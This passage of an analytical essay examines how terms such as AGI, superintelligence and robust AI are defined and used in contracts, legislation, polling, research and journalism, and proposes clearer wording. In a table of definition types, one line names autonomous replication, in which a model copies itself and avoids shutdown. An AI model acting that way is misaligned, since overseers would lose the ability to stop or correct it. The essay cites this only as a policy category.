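If the SEC did require the term, it could create the kind of confusion that its power over definitions is supposed to prevent. For example, a supermarket chain that uses a simple forecasting program to order milk would have to call the program "super intelligence" in its annual report. The statement would be accurate under the order's definition, but an investor who knew the research meaning could think the company owned something extraordinary. The SEC could reduce the risk by making companies print the definition next to the term, though the new name would then add nothing to the definition.

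### The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

A vague term can matter more in a contract, because money may depend on whether it applies. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI later said on its website that its board would decide when it had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI used its charter's definition of AGI, which is based on "most economically valuable work".

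The clause gave the two companies opposite interests in what counted as AGI. Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's best technology if AGI had been declared early, and the charter's wording was vague enough for them to disagree.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than the ability to do "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't show how many kinds of work a system can do. A very profitable system that only placed advertisements could qualify, while one that could do any job might not if competitors sold equally good systems cheaply and kept its profits low.

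The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it. Until 2032, Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

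This settled who would decide, but the announcement didn't include a definition for the panel to apply, so two honest panels could have reached different verdicts on the same system. The fixed dates reduced the uncertainty more, because less of the agreement then depended on the verdict.

In April 2026, the companies went further, making OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. The payments therefore didn't depend on whether Greg Brockman was right when he suggested in September that GPT-6 Astra might be remembered as the first AGI.

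Of these cases, the agreement is the best evidence that an unclear term had practical consequences. The companies wrote AGI into their contract, then added an outside panel and fixed dates, and later removed the link between AGI and the payments. It is less clear how much of this was due to the definition, because the companies were also negotiating over OpenAI's corporate structure and its use of other cloud providers, and might have changed the terms anyway.

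### Does talk of AGI distort governance?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Myth of AGI* that the idea of a coming general intelligence is an illusion that distorts digital governance and distracts from it. He says policymakers should deal with particular uses of AI instead of preparing for one all-powerful machine.

Some evidence suggests that definitions affect the advice policymakers receive. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run exercises in which recommendations varied with the definition of AGI. This is to be expected if the term covers very different things. A government that expects a good office assistant might plan for retraining, while one that expects a machine able to design weapons might plan for security. But recommendations made in an exercise may have little influence on what a government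 does.

Lawmakers can also avoid the problem by writing rules that don't depend on the word. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, whether or not anyone considers them AGI. GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ by the estimate given earlier, roughly 1/300 of that threshold. The EU's AI Act also uses compute thresholds. Developers may dispute where such a threshold is set, but they can usually calculate whether a model exceeds it.

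The same approach works even when a bill uses the term "superintelligence". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains. Many researchers would call that AGI. But the bill's testing programme applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could work out whether it was covered without settling the terminology. US bills on superintelligence introduced in 2026 also use a compute threshold.

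The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on the day of his executive order is similar. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", which by the order's definition would include the canteen's sandwich program. But the commitments, which include independent audits and oversight by a board committee, are for companies that train and deploy "frontier models", as Arnold & Porter report, so they wouldn't cover the canteen.

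These examples are good evidence against the claim that governing advanced AI requires an agreed meaning of AGI. They don't fully answer Mueller, because a precise law can still address the wrong problem. Training compute is a poor guide to the harm a system does in a particular use. The program that scores welfare claimants might need less computing power than a phone has, so no threshold for frontier models will ever cover it. If lawmakers spent all their time on those thresholds, claimants could lose their benefits because of errors that nobody had checked for.

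The hardest part of Mueller's accusation to prove is that talk of AGI made lawmakers neglect ordinary systems. Lawmakers can regulate more than one thing, and the AI Act has rules for the most powerful models and separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Proving neglect would require evidence that lawmakers dropped or delayed a rule on ordinary systems because they were busy with AGI. The timing of a delay wouldn't be enough, since competing priorities or industry lobbying could also explain it.

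## Do these words change what the public believes about AI?

Misleading terms can do harm even if no law or contract uses them, because they can lead people to expect the wrong things from AI. Experiments suggest that a system's name can change how people judge it. But pollsters have mostly asked the public about "AI" rather than "AGI" or "superintelligence", so there is little direct evidence of how those two terms have affected people's beliefs.

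### Do people know the terms?

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 96% of US adults had heard or read at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot was 48%, up from 26% in 2022, although Pew changed the introduction to the question in 2026.

Many people also feel well informed about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) described AI as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do" and asked people how much they felt they knew about it. In March, 45% answered "a great deal" or "a good amount", about the same as the 47% who did a year earlier.

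People can feel informed about AI without knowing its vocabulary. In April 2026, the polling company YouGov asked Americans what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% correctly chose "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. Among people who used AI every day, 41% got it right. Even that question is an easy test, because someone could know what "AGI" stands for and still think it means a conscious machine.

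The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, surveyed Americans about advanced systems "of the type often referred to as" AGI and superintelligence, and reported that Americans were wary of such systems. But the survey measured attitudes to the technology, and people can have a firm opinion about it without knowing what experts call it.

There is even less evidence about "robust". YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 adult US citizens about AI between 31 March and 2 April. None of the 30 questions it published contains the word "robust", "AGI" or "superintelligence", though it did not publish another 55 questions it asked. A pollster could test whether people confuse "robust" with "general" by asking them whether a "robust" AI system is one that can do many kinds of task.

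### What people think AI can do

YouGov's survey does show what people believed about AI's abilities, whatever they called them. It asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks, both now and in ten years' time. Each person rated a random 15 of the tasks. The table gives the results for six of them, leaving out people who answered "about equal" or "not sure":

| Task | AI is better now | AI is worse now | AI will be better in ten years | AI will be worse in ten years |
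|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% | 23% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 38% | 31% | 34% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% | 22% | 41% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 48% | 21% | 44% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 58% | 13% | 56% |

The public doesn't think AI is equally good at everything. Nearly half thought it translated better than professionals, but only a tenth thought it made better ethical decisions. People also expected surprisingly little progress. The margin of error is at least 3.8 points, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance. But if talk of AGI had convinced most people that machines would soon match professionals at every task, the figures for ten years' time would be far higher.

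Questions about intelligence in general give a different impression. In the same survey, 10% said AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it was very or somewhat likely to become so. In a separate poll, YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking ability with that of 13 public figures and with their own. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's was the only thinking ability that more people rated above AI's than below it.

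These results are compatible, because a typical American isn't a surgeon. Someone can reasonably believe that AI thinks better than they do and still want a human to operate on them. But a journalist could report either that Americans believe in superhuman AI, citing the general questions, or that they don't, citing the task ratings.

When YouGov asked separately about consciousness, 7% said that some AI systems were already conscious, and another 33% thought that some definitely or probably would be. That total of 40% compares with 54% who thought that AI was or would probably become more intelligent than people. At least 14% therefore expected superior intelligence without expecting consciousness. These people distinguished between ability and mind, which many definitions of "strong AI" don't do. The published totals don't show how many of the others made the same distinction.

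### Does a different name change people's judgement?

In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues described decision-making software to people under different names, including the three in the title. The name affected how people perceived and evaluated the software, including how complex they thought it was and how much they trusted it.

This is good evidence that a label can change people's beliefs about the same system. But Langer and colleagues compared established names for software, so their experiments don't show what effect "AGI" or "super intelligence" would have. To test those names, researchers could describe the same loan-approval program to all participants, but call it "AI" for half of them and "super intelligence" for the rest. They could then ask what else the program can do, how well it would handle an unusual application,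 and whether it understands what a loan is. If the new name raised expectations on all three questions, it would be causing people to confuse breadth, robustness and mind.

### What people infer from one answer

People also judge AI systems by trying them, which can lead them to take evidence of one property as evidence of another even if nobody uses a misleading word. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these inferences. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements without naming any model, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

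In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most people kept their original estimate. This suggests that one impressive answer doesn't necessarily convince people that a system can do anything.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds, and then showed participants more of the question pairs for which it predicted a change. The predictions suggest that people generalise selectively. A wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change what they expected on a metabolism question, but a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change what they expected on arithmetic. Wrong answers also mattered more than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted on average a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

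Some of the inferences people did make were wrong. Participants who saw the model Llama-2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do a sum, but it got the sum wrong. They had taken success at one task as evidence of ability at another, so they overestimated the model's breadth. Others saw it keep track of which football player was in which position, and became more confident about an almost identical puzzle, which it failed. They had expected it to solve the puzzle again after a small change in wording, so they overestimated its robustness. Both inferences would be sensible about a person, because an economics student can normally add up, and somebody who solves a puzzle can normally solve it again with the names changed.

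These mistakes can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic perfectly. Model A can't do anything else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Model A's user notices its limits and gives it only arithmetic. Model B's user concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. As a result, Model A gets every question right, while Model B gets a third of its questions wrong.

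To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For each question, the score is

*b* if the model is right, and α × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong,

where *b* is the chance that people give the model of being right, and α (alpha) is how much a mistake matters compared with a right answer. They add up the scores and divide by the highest total possible. A user should rely on the model only if *b* is at least α ÷ (1 + α). If mistakes and right answers matter equally (α = 1), this threshold is 50%. If a mistake matters 99 times as much, it is 99%.

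| Model | Score with a 50% threshold | Score with a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Alpaca (a much smaller model) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, where Alpaca scored best. This is probably because GPT-4 gives more right answers, so people see more successes and raise their expectations, even for questions it will get wrong.

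Despite the reversal, the gap between the models at the 99% threshold is only 0.013. At that threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to the average of 1 − *b* for those questions. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that people would give either model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it was going to get wrong. People's overconfidence in both models was a much bigger problem than the difference between them.

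These scores are also partly simulated, because the researchers used BERT's predictions of people's expectations. Participants saw only one answer at a time, whereas regular users see hundreds and may learn where a model fails. Vafa and colleagues expect people's inferences to change as they get to know the technology, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

### Headlines and explainers

Journalists sometimes add to the confusion when they explain terms. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports a YouGov survey in which 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. It then explains superintelligence as "artificial general intelligence (AGI)", equating AI far beyond human ability with human-level AI. Readers who accept this explanation could conclude that most Americans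 want to prevent human-level AI, but someone who wants to ban superintelligence could still welcome a machine that does office work as well as a person.

Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) is clearer. It appeared on 23 September, the day after Trump proposed the new name at the United Nations, and its full headline includes the words "The Term Already Means Something Else". According to the article's summary, the term describes hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across a broad range of tasks. This description covers both breadth and level of performance, and makes clear that the machines don't exist yet.

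An explainer that Business Today published a week later mostly separates performance from breadth. It describes AI as the broad category and superintelligence as a hypothetical level within it, and points out that an AI system could discover a drug faster than human researchers but be of little use for anything else. However, it then arranges AI in four stages: narrow, increasingly general, human-level general and superintelligent. Although the article says this isn't a standard scale, the stages still suggest that performance rises with breadth. A superhuman chess engine, for example, would be in the lowest stage, below GPT-3, which was weak at arithmetic.

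### Reactions to "super intelligence"

Trump's renaming of AI in September 2026 might have been a chance to measure the effect of a name, but the best-known votes on it were his own, and they don't show what the wider public thinks because people decided for themselves whether to take part. On 19 September he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". NDTV Profit's *'Very Ineloquent'* reports that almost 30,000 people voted within about an hour, with "Superior Intelligence" leading on 42%. Trump eventually chose none of the three, as IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* points out. In a later vote, "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence".

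On the day Trump signed the order, Quinnipiac released a representative poll that found 25% approved of how he was handling AI and 58% disapproved, according to NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！民調僅25%挺他 法律效力也成謎*, a Taiwanese news report. The poll wasn't about the name, and Quinnipiac had finished its interviews two days before the order, so the result can't be a reaction to it.

Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, called the name "a poor choice of new brand" in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026). He argued that if "artificial" already makes people afraid, "super" will probably worry them more. His prediction is plausible, but he didn't present a test of it. It also concerns people's feelings, and a name could frighten them without changing what they believe AI can do.

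There are better figures on how many people use the name "super intelligence". In EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026), the CNN analyst Harry Enten reports that "artificial intelligence" was the more popular Google search in all 50 states. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cites a Washington Post analysis that found the new name in only about one in 12 posts about AI by Republican politicians. But using the name doesn't show belief in it. A lobbyist told AFP that companies would use it when communicating with the administration, which they could do without thinking that their software was superintelligent.

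The closest thing to a measured effect comes from a survey of businesses. The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they use AI, and its questions now say "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI". IBTimes UK gives the results for 19 October to 1 November and for the previous survey:

| Does the business use it? | Previous survey | Latest survey |
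|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

If the new name caused the change, it mainly made businesses less willing to answer "no". A shop owner who was sure that she didn't use AI might be less sure about something called "Super Intelligence", even with the note. But the published files don't show when the wording changed, and the Bureau hasn't explained the increase. It could test whether the name was the cause by sending the old wording to a random half of the businesses and the new wording to the rest.

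### Does talk of AGI hide the faults of present systems?

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, which has the same title as Mueller's article, argue that talk of AGI misleads people into thinking that an existing program that is good at one thing, predicting words, can also fill gaps in social services or solve climate change. As an example, they report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve the climate problem. They also accuse the industry of using the idea of AGI to avoid accountability for the harm it does now.

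In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains why such promises are hard to disprove. "Deep hype" consists of promises too vague and too distant for anyone to check today. A company that fails with a narrowly defined product such as insulin has trouble recovering because everyone knows what insulin is supposed to do, whereas a company that promises AGI can change the definition or the date.

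Hanna and Bender understate how many things language models can do. But they are right that this breadth isn't evidence that a model can fix the climate, and their examples show that powerful people do talk as if it were. Their article and Belsunces Gonçalves's paper cover what leaders in technology and politics say, but neither measures whether the public believes it. Many people seem well aware of AI's faults. In YouGov's spring survey, 45% had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, while 47% had a fair amount or a great deal.

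One argument for these terms is that people need a way to discuss systems that companies are trying to build but haven't built yet. The Future of Life Institute notes that leading developers have openly said they are racing towards "expert-level or superhuman AI". Voters can't support or oppose that goal if nobody tells them about it. Describing only today's faults could also mislead people, because models can improve quickly, as OpenAI's did on ARC-AGI-3 between July and September 2026.

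*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% said so. But the poll doesn't show that talk of AGI caused their concern, since people can worry about AI because of fake videos or job losses without having heard the term.

The task ratings suggest that warnings about AGI had not convinced the public by April 2026 that AI would soon match professionals at most tasks, if that was their purpose. They also count against the fear that most people already think AI can do everything. A minority hold beliefs that go well beyond the evidence, such as the 7% who said that some AI systems were already conscious. That would be millions of adults, but nobody has shown that they got the idea from the words "AGI" or "superintelligence" rather than from films or from talking to a chatbot.

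## How can writers and lawmakers keep the terms apart?

Writers and lawmakers can define their terms, but a definition that suits one purpose can be useless for another. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes between defining AI to build it, to study its effects and to regulate it. An engineer can work towards a goal that nobody knows how to measure yet, but a court needs a definition it can use to decide whether a company broke the law on a given day.

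### Four kinds of definition

The review sorts 69 terms for advanced AI by what they describe:

| What the definition describes | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system's nature, or "essence" | Strong AI, AGI, superintelligence | People disagree about what the terms mean and how to test for them |
| How developers build it | Whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain | Developers may succeed by another method |
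| Its effect on society | Transformative AI | The effect may be clear only afterwards |
| Its dangerous abilities | Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and avoids shutdown | Someone has to think of the danger in advance |

These categories don't separate the terms that people confuse most. Searle's "strong AI" and Marcus's "robust artificial intelligence" are both in the first row, although Searle's term is about minds and Marcus's is about dependable ability.

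The categories are more useful for choosing what a law should target, and the review considers the last one the most promising. A model that can design a chemical weapon is dangerous even if it can't do anything else, so a law against that danger doesn't need to mention generality.

A law's wording still has to match the danger it is meant to prevent. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

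A popular term can also have several kinds of definition. Some people define a "frontier model" by its training compute, some by its dangerous abilities, and others by comparison with the best existing models. Under the last definition, a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon would stop being "frontier" once better models came out, though it would be as dangerous as before.

### Are newer terms any clearer?

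Some writers use "transformative AI" instead of "AGI", but this term has competing definitions too. One definition in the review requires a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Another requires world economic growth to speed up tenfold, for example from 3% a year to 30%. A third covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. This third definition includes GPT-3, which changed the world far less than farming did, and excludes superintelligence, which would probably change the world enormously.

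The first two definitions are clearer, but a regulator deciding whether a company may release a model can't wait for the growth figures.

"Powerful AI" sounds less like science fiction than "AGI", which may help some readers. But a chess engine is powerful at chess, so a writer who uses the phrase still has to say what range of tasks the system can do and how well it does them. "AGI" would be just as clear with the same details added.

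### A procedure for claims of AGI

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones proposes checking a definition of AGI before using it to judge a system. The user rates the definition high, partial or low on five questions:

1. Is there a test that independent people could run and a system could fail?
2. Does the system need breadth, either across fields chosen in advance or on tasks it wasn't prepared for?
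3. Is it clear whether the system must act on its own, or whether responding to prompts is enough?
4. Is it clear whom or what to compare the system with?
5. Can people compare results over time, without anyone changing the standard after seeing them?

The user then records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal against it, and who may change the rules. There is no total score, because a total would hide a definition's particular weaknesses. Aguilera Briones gives these ratings:

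| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

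The first row is a composite of common claims rather than any one person's definition.

Aguilera Briones applies the procedure to the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Suppose a system beats such an adult at 60 tasks that its developer chose, but can't remember anything from the day before. It could count as AGI under the definition in the first row, but it would not under *A Definition of AGI*, which requires a system to match the same kind of adult across the whole range of abilities.

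Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge whether the claim is true until the claimant specifies the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and who certifies the result. A company could specify all four in one sentence: "By the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, our model matches a well-educated adult in all ten domains, on tests that an outside laboratory chose and marked." Other people could then check whether that sentence is true.

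The procedure has had little testing. Working alone, Aguilera Briones designed the questions, chose the definitions and rated them, so other raters might disagree. The procedure also gives no way to choose between equally clear definitions. *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's definition get identical ratings, but a system with a wide range of abilities that learned new skills slowly could do well by the first and badly by the second.

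### Should researchers drop AGI as a goal?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors want researchers to stop organising their field around AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they recommend pursuing many specific goals and giving other disciplines and the people affected more say in choosing them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term "artificial general intelligence" creates an illusion of agreement. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model can do, its performance on unseen data and the variety of inputs it accepts. A team that promises a "more general" model can put off deciding which of these it wants. They call this delay "generality debt", comparing it to the shortcuts programmers take and have to fix later.

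Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, gave an example of a different goal in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, an interview with Hendrix (2025). She had worked for an assistive technology company, where the aim was to help people. A specific goal in that field might be a device that lets someone who can't speak produce a sentence in five seconds. Engineers could test the device without deciding whether it was a step towards AGI.

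The main alternative is to keep the goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this might avoid some of the problems, and Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that many accounts of AGI were "incredibly thoughtful". However, they argue that "intelligence" and "generality" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. This is plausible, since the names of other software affect how people judge it, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't test whether the term "AGI" has that effect.

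People can drop the goal and still use the word. The Institute for Law & AI's review argues that using it helps the public hold companies to account for the goals they announce, even if the companies can't reach them.

### Disputes that a definition won't settle

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people define AGI differently partly because they disagree about which forms of intelligence are worth having, and that treating the definition as a technical question hides this political disagreement.

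In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described words, such as "art" and "democracy", whose proper use people will always dispute with good arguments on each side. He illustrated this with an imaginary bowling championship that has no points or judges. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays best. All three qualities matter in bowling, so the supporters can give sensible reasons for their views without ever settling the argument.

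According to Gallie, such a word must praise an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently. What counts as success must also be able to change unpredictably with circumstances, and each side must know that others dispute its use of the word.

He then considered the objection that the teams may just be playing different games, in which case separate names would end the dispute. He answered that they are competing for the same title if they all learned from the same admired example, such as a great team of the past, and are each trying to match it in their own way.

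For AGI, that example could be the human mind. Chollet emphasises how efficiently people learn, OpenAI's charter emphasises the work they do, and *A Definition of AGI* emphasises their range of mental abilities. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition, but the comparison seems reasonable.

"Strong AI" seems to have two different meanings. Searle used it for a machine that understands, while many engineers use it for a machine with human-level ability. They could use separate terms without giving up anything they believe. So could two researchers who both call a model "robust", one because it copes with blurred photographs and the other because it resists attacks.

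A loosely defined word can still help people find others interested in a subject and discuss it. The review points out that "environment" also has unclear boundaries, yet environmental policy is still meaningful. A government can have an environment minister without defining "environment" exactly, but its limit on river pollution should be in milligrams per litre. Similarly, a parliamentary inquiry can use "AGI" in its title, but the term is too vague to determine when a ban begins.

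### Rewriting "our system is robust"

Suppose a company sells a program that reads the total due on an invoice, and advertises it with the sentence "Our system is robust." Following Freiesleben and Grote's account of robustness, it could write this instead:

> The program reads the total due on printed English invoices. We tested it on 2,000 invoices that were not in its training data, first as clean scans and then as phone photographs in office lighting. It read 97% of the scans and 95% of the photographs correctly. Before the test, we decided to accept a drop in accuracy of at most three percentage points.

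This names the task, the change in conditions, the tolerance and the test. It matters that the company chose the tolerance first, because otherwise it could see a fall of six points and then announce that seven was acceptable.

The number of invoices matters too. Suppose the program read 60 invoices correctly only as scans and 20 correctly only as photographs. The fall is 40 out of 2,000, or two points. The 95% margin of error is roughly

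1.96 × √(number of invoices with a different result) ÷ number of invoices,

which is 1.96 × √80 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.9 points. The true fall is therefore probably between 1.1 and 2.9 points, within the tolerance. With only 200 invoices and the same rates, the margin would be about 2.8 points, so the true fall could be nearly five points and the company couldn't be confident that its program met the standard.

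The new claim doesn't cover handwritten invoices, or a fraudster who hides false figures in the background. A buyer can see this from the text, whereas "robust" might seem to include both.

A specific claim is longer, and a competitor that just writes "robust" may sound more impressive. For a brochure, the company could shorten the claim to "95% accurate on phone photos of printed invoices, 97% on scans" and publish the details elsewhere. Buyers can help by asking every seller to run the same test.

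### Rewriting an exclusion for "strong or general AI"

The White House's draft guidance of January 2020 excluded "strong" or "general" AI. Suppose a health ministry makes the same mistake in rules that require hospitals to test AI systems before using them:

> These rules do not apply to strong or general AI.

A clearer version would deal with breadth, level of performance and consciousness separately:

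> These rules do not apply to an AI system that meets both a breadth test and a performance test. To meet the breadth test, it must reach the pass mark in at least 80 of the 100 hospital tasks listed in the schedule. To meet the performance test, it must do at least as well as the median employee who does the task, in at least 90% of the tasks it passes. Whether a system is or may be conscious does not affect whether these rules apply.

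The two versions cover different systems:

| System | Original clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| Program that only reads X-rays, better than most radiologists | Covered, unless "strong" means "very good" | Covered, because it fails (a) |
| The same program, if it might be conscious | Possibly excluded, if "strong" means having a mind | Covered, because (c) makes consciousness irrelevant |
| Chatbot that passes 85 tasks but matches staff at only 20 | Excluded if "general" means broad, covered if it means human-level | Covered, because it fails (b) |
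| System that passes 95 tasks and matches staff at 90 | Excluded on most readings | Excluded, because it meets (a) and (b) |

The review cites six criteria from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. A legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The new clause is much more precise than the old one but less practicable, because someone has to write 100 tests, measure how well the median employee does on each, and update them as hospital work changes. A hospital wouldn't know whether the rules applied to a new system until someone had run the tests.

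The clearer wording also exposes a bad policy. It exempts the system that hospitals would probably rely on most, and gives developers a reason to aim for the exemption. If the ministry didn't intend this, it could drop the exclusion and define the scope by use:

> These rules apply to any AI system that a hospital uses to diagnose or treat patients.

This covers every system in the table when a hospital uses it for those purposes, and nobody has to measure the system's breadth or decide whether it is conscious. But it wouldn't address dangers that exist before anyone has chosen a use, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon. For those, lawmakers would still need a rule about the model itself, based on its dangerous abilities or, less directly, its training compute.
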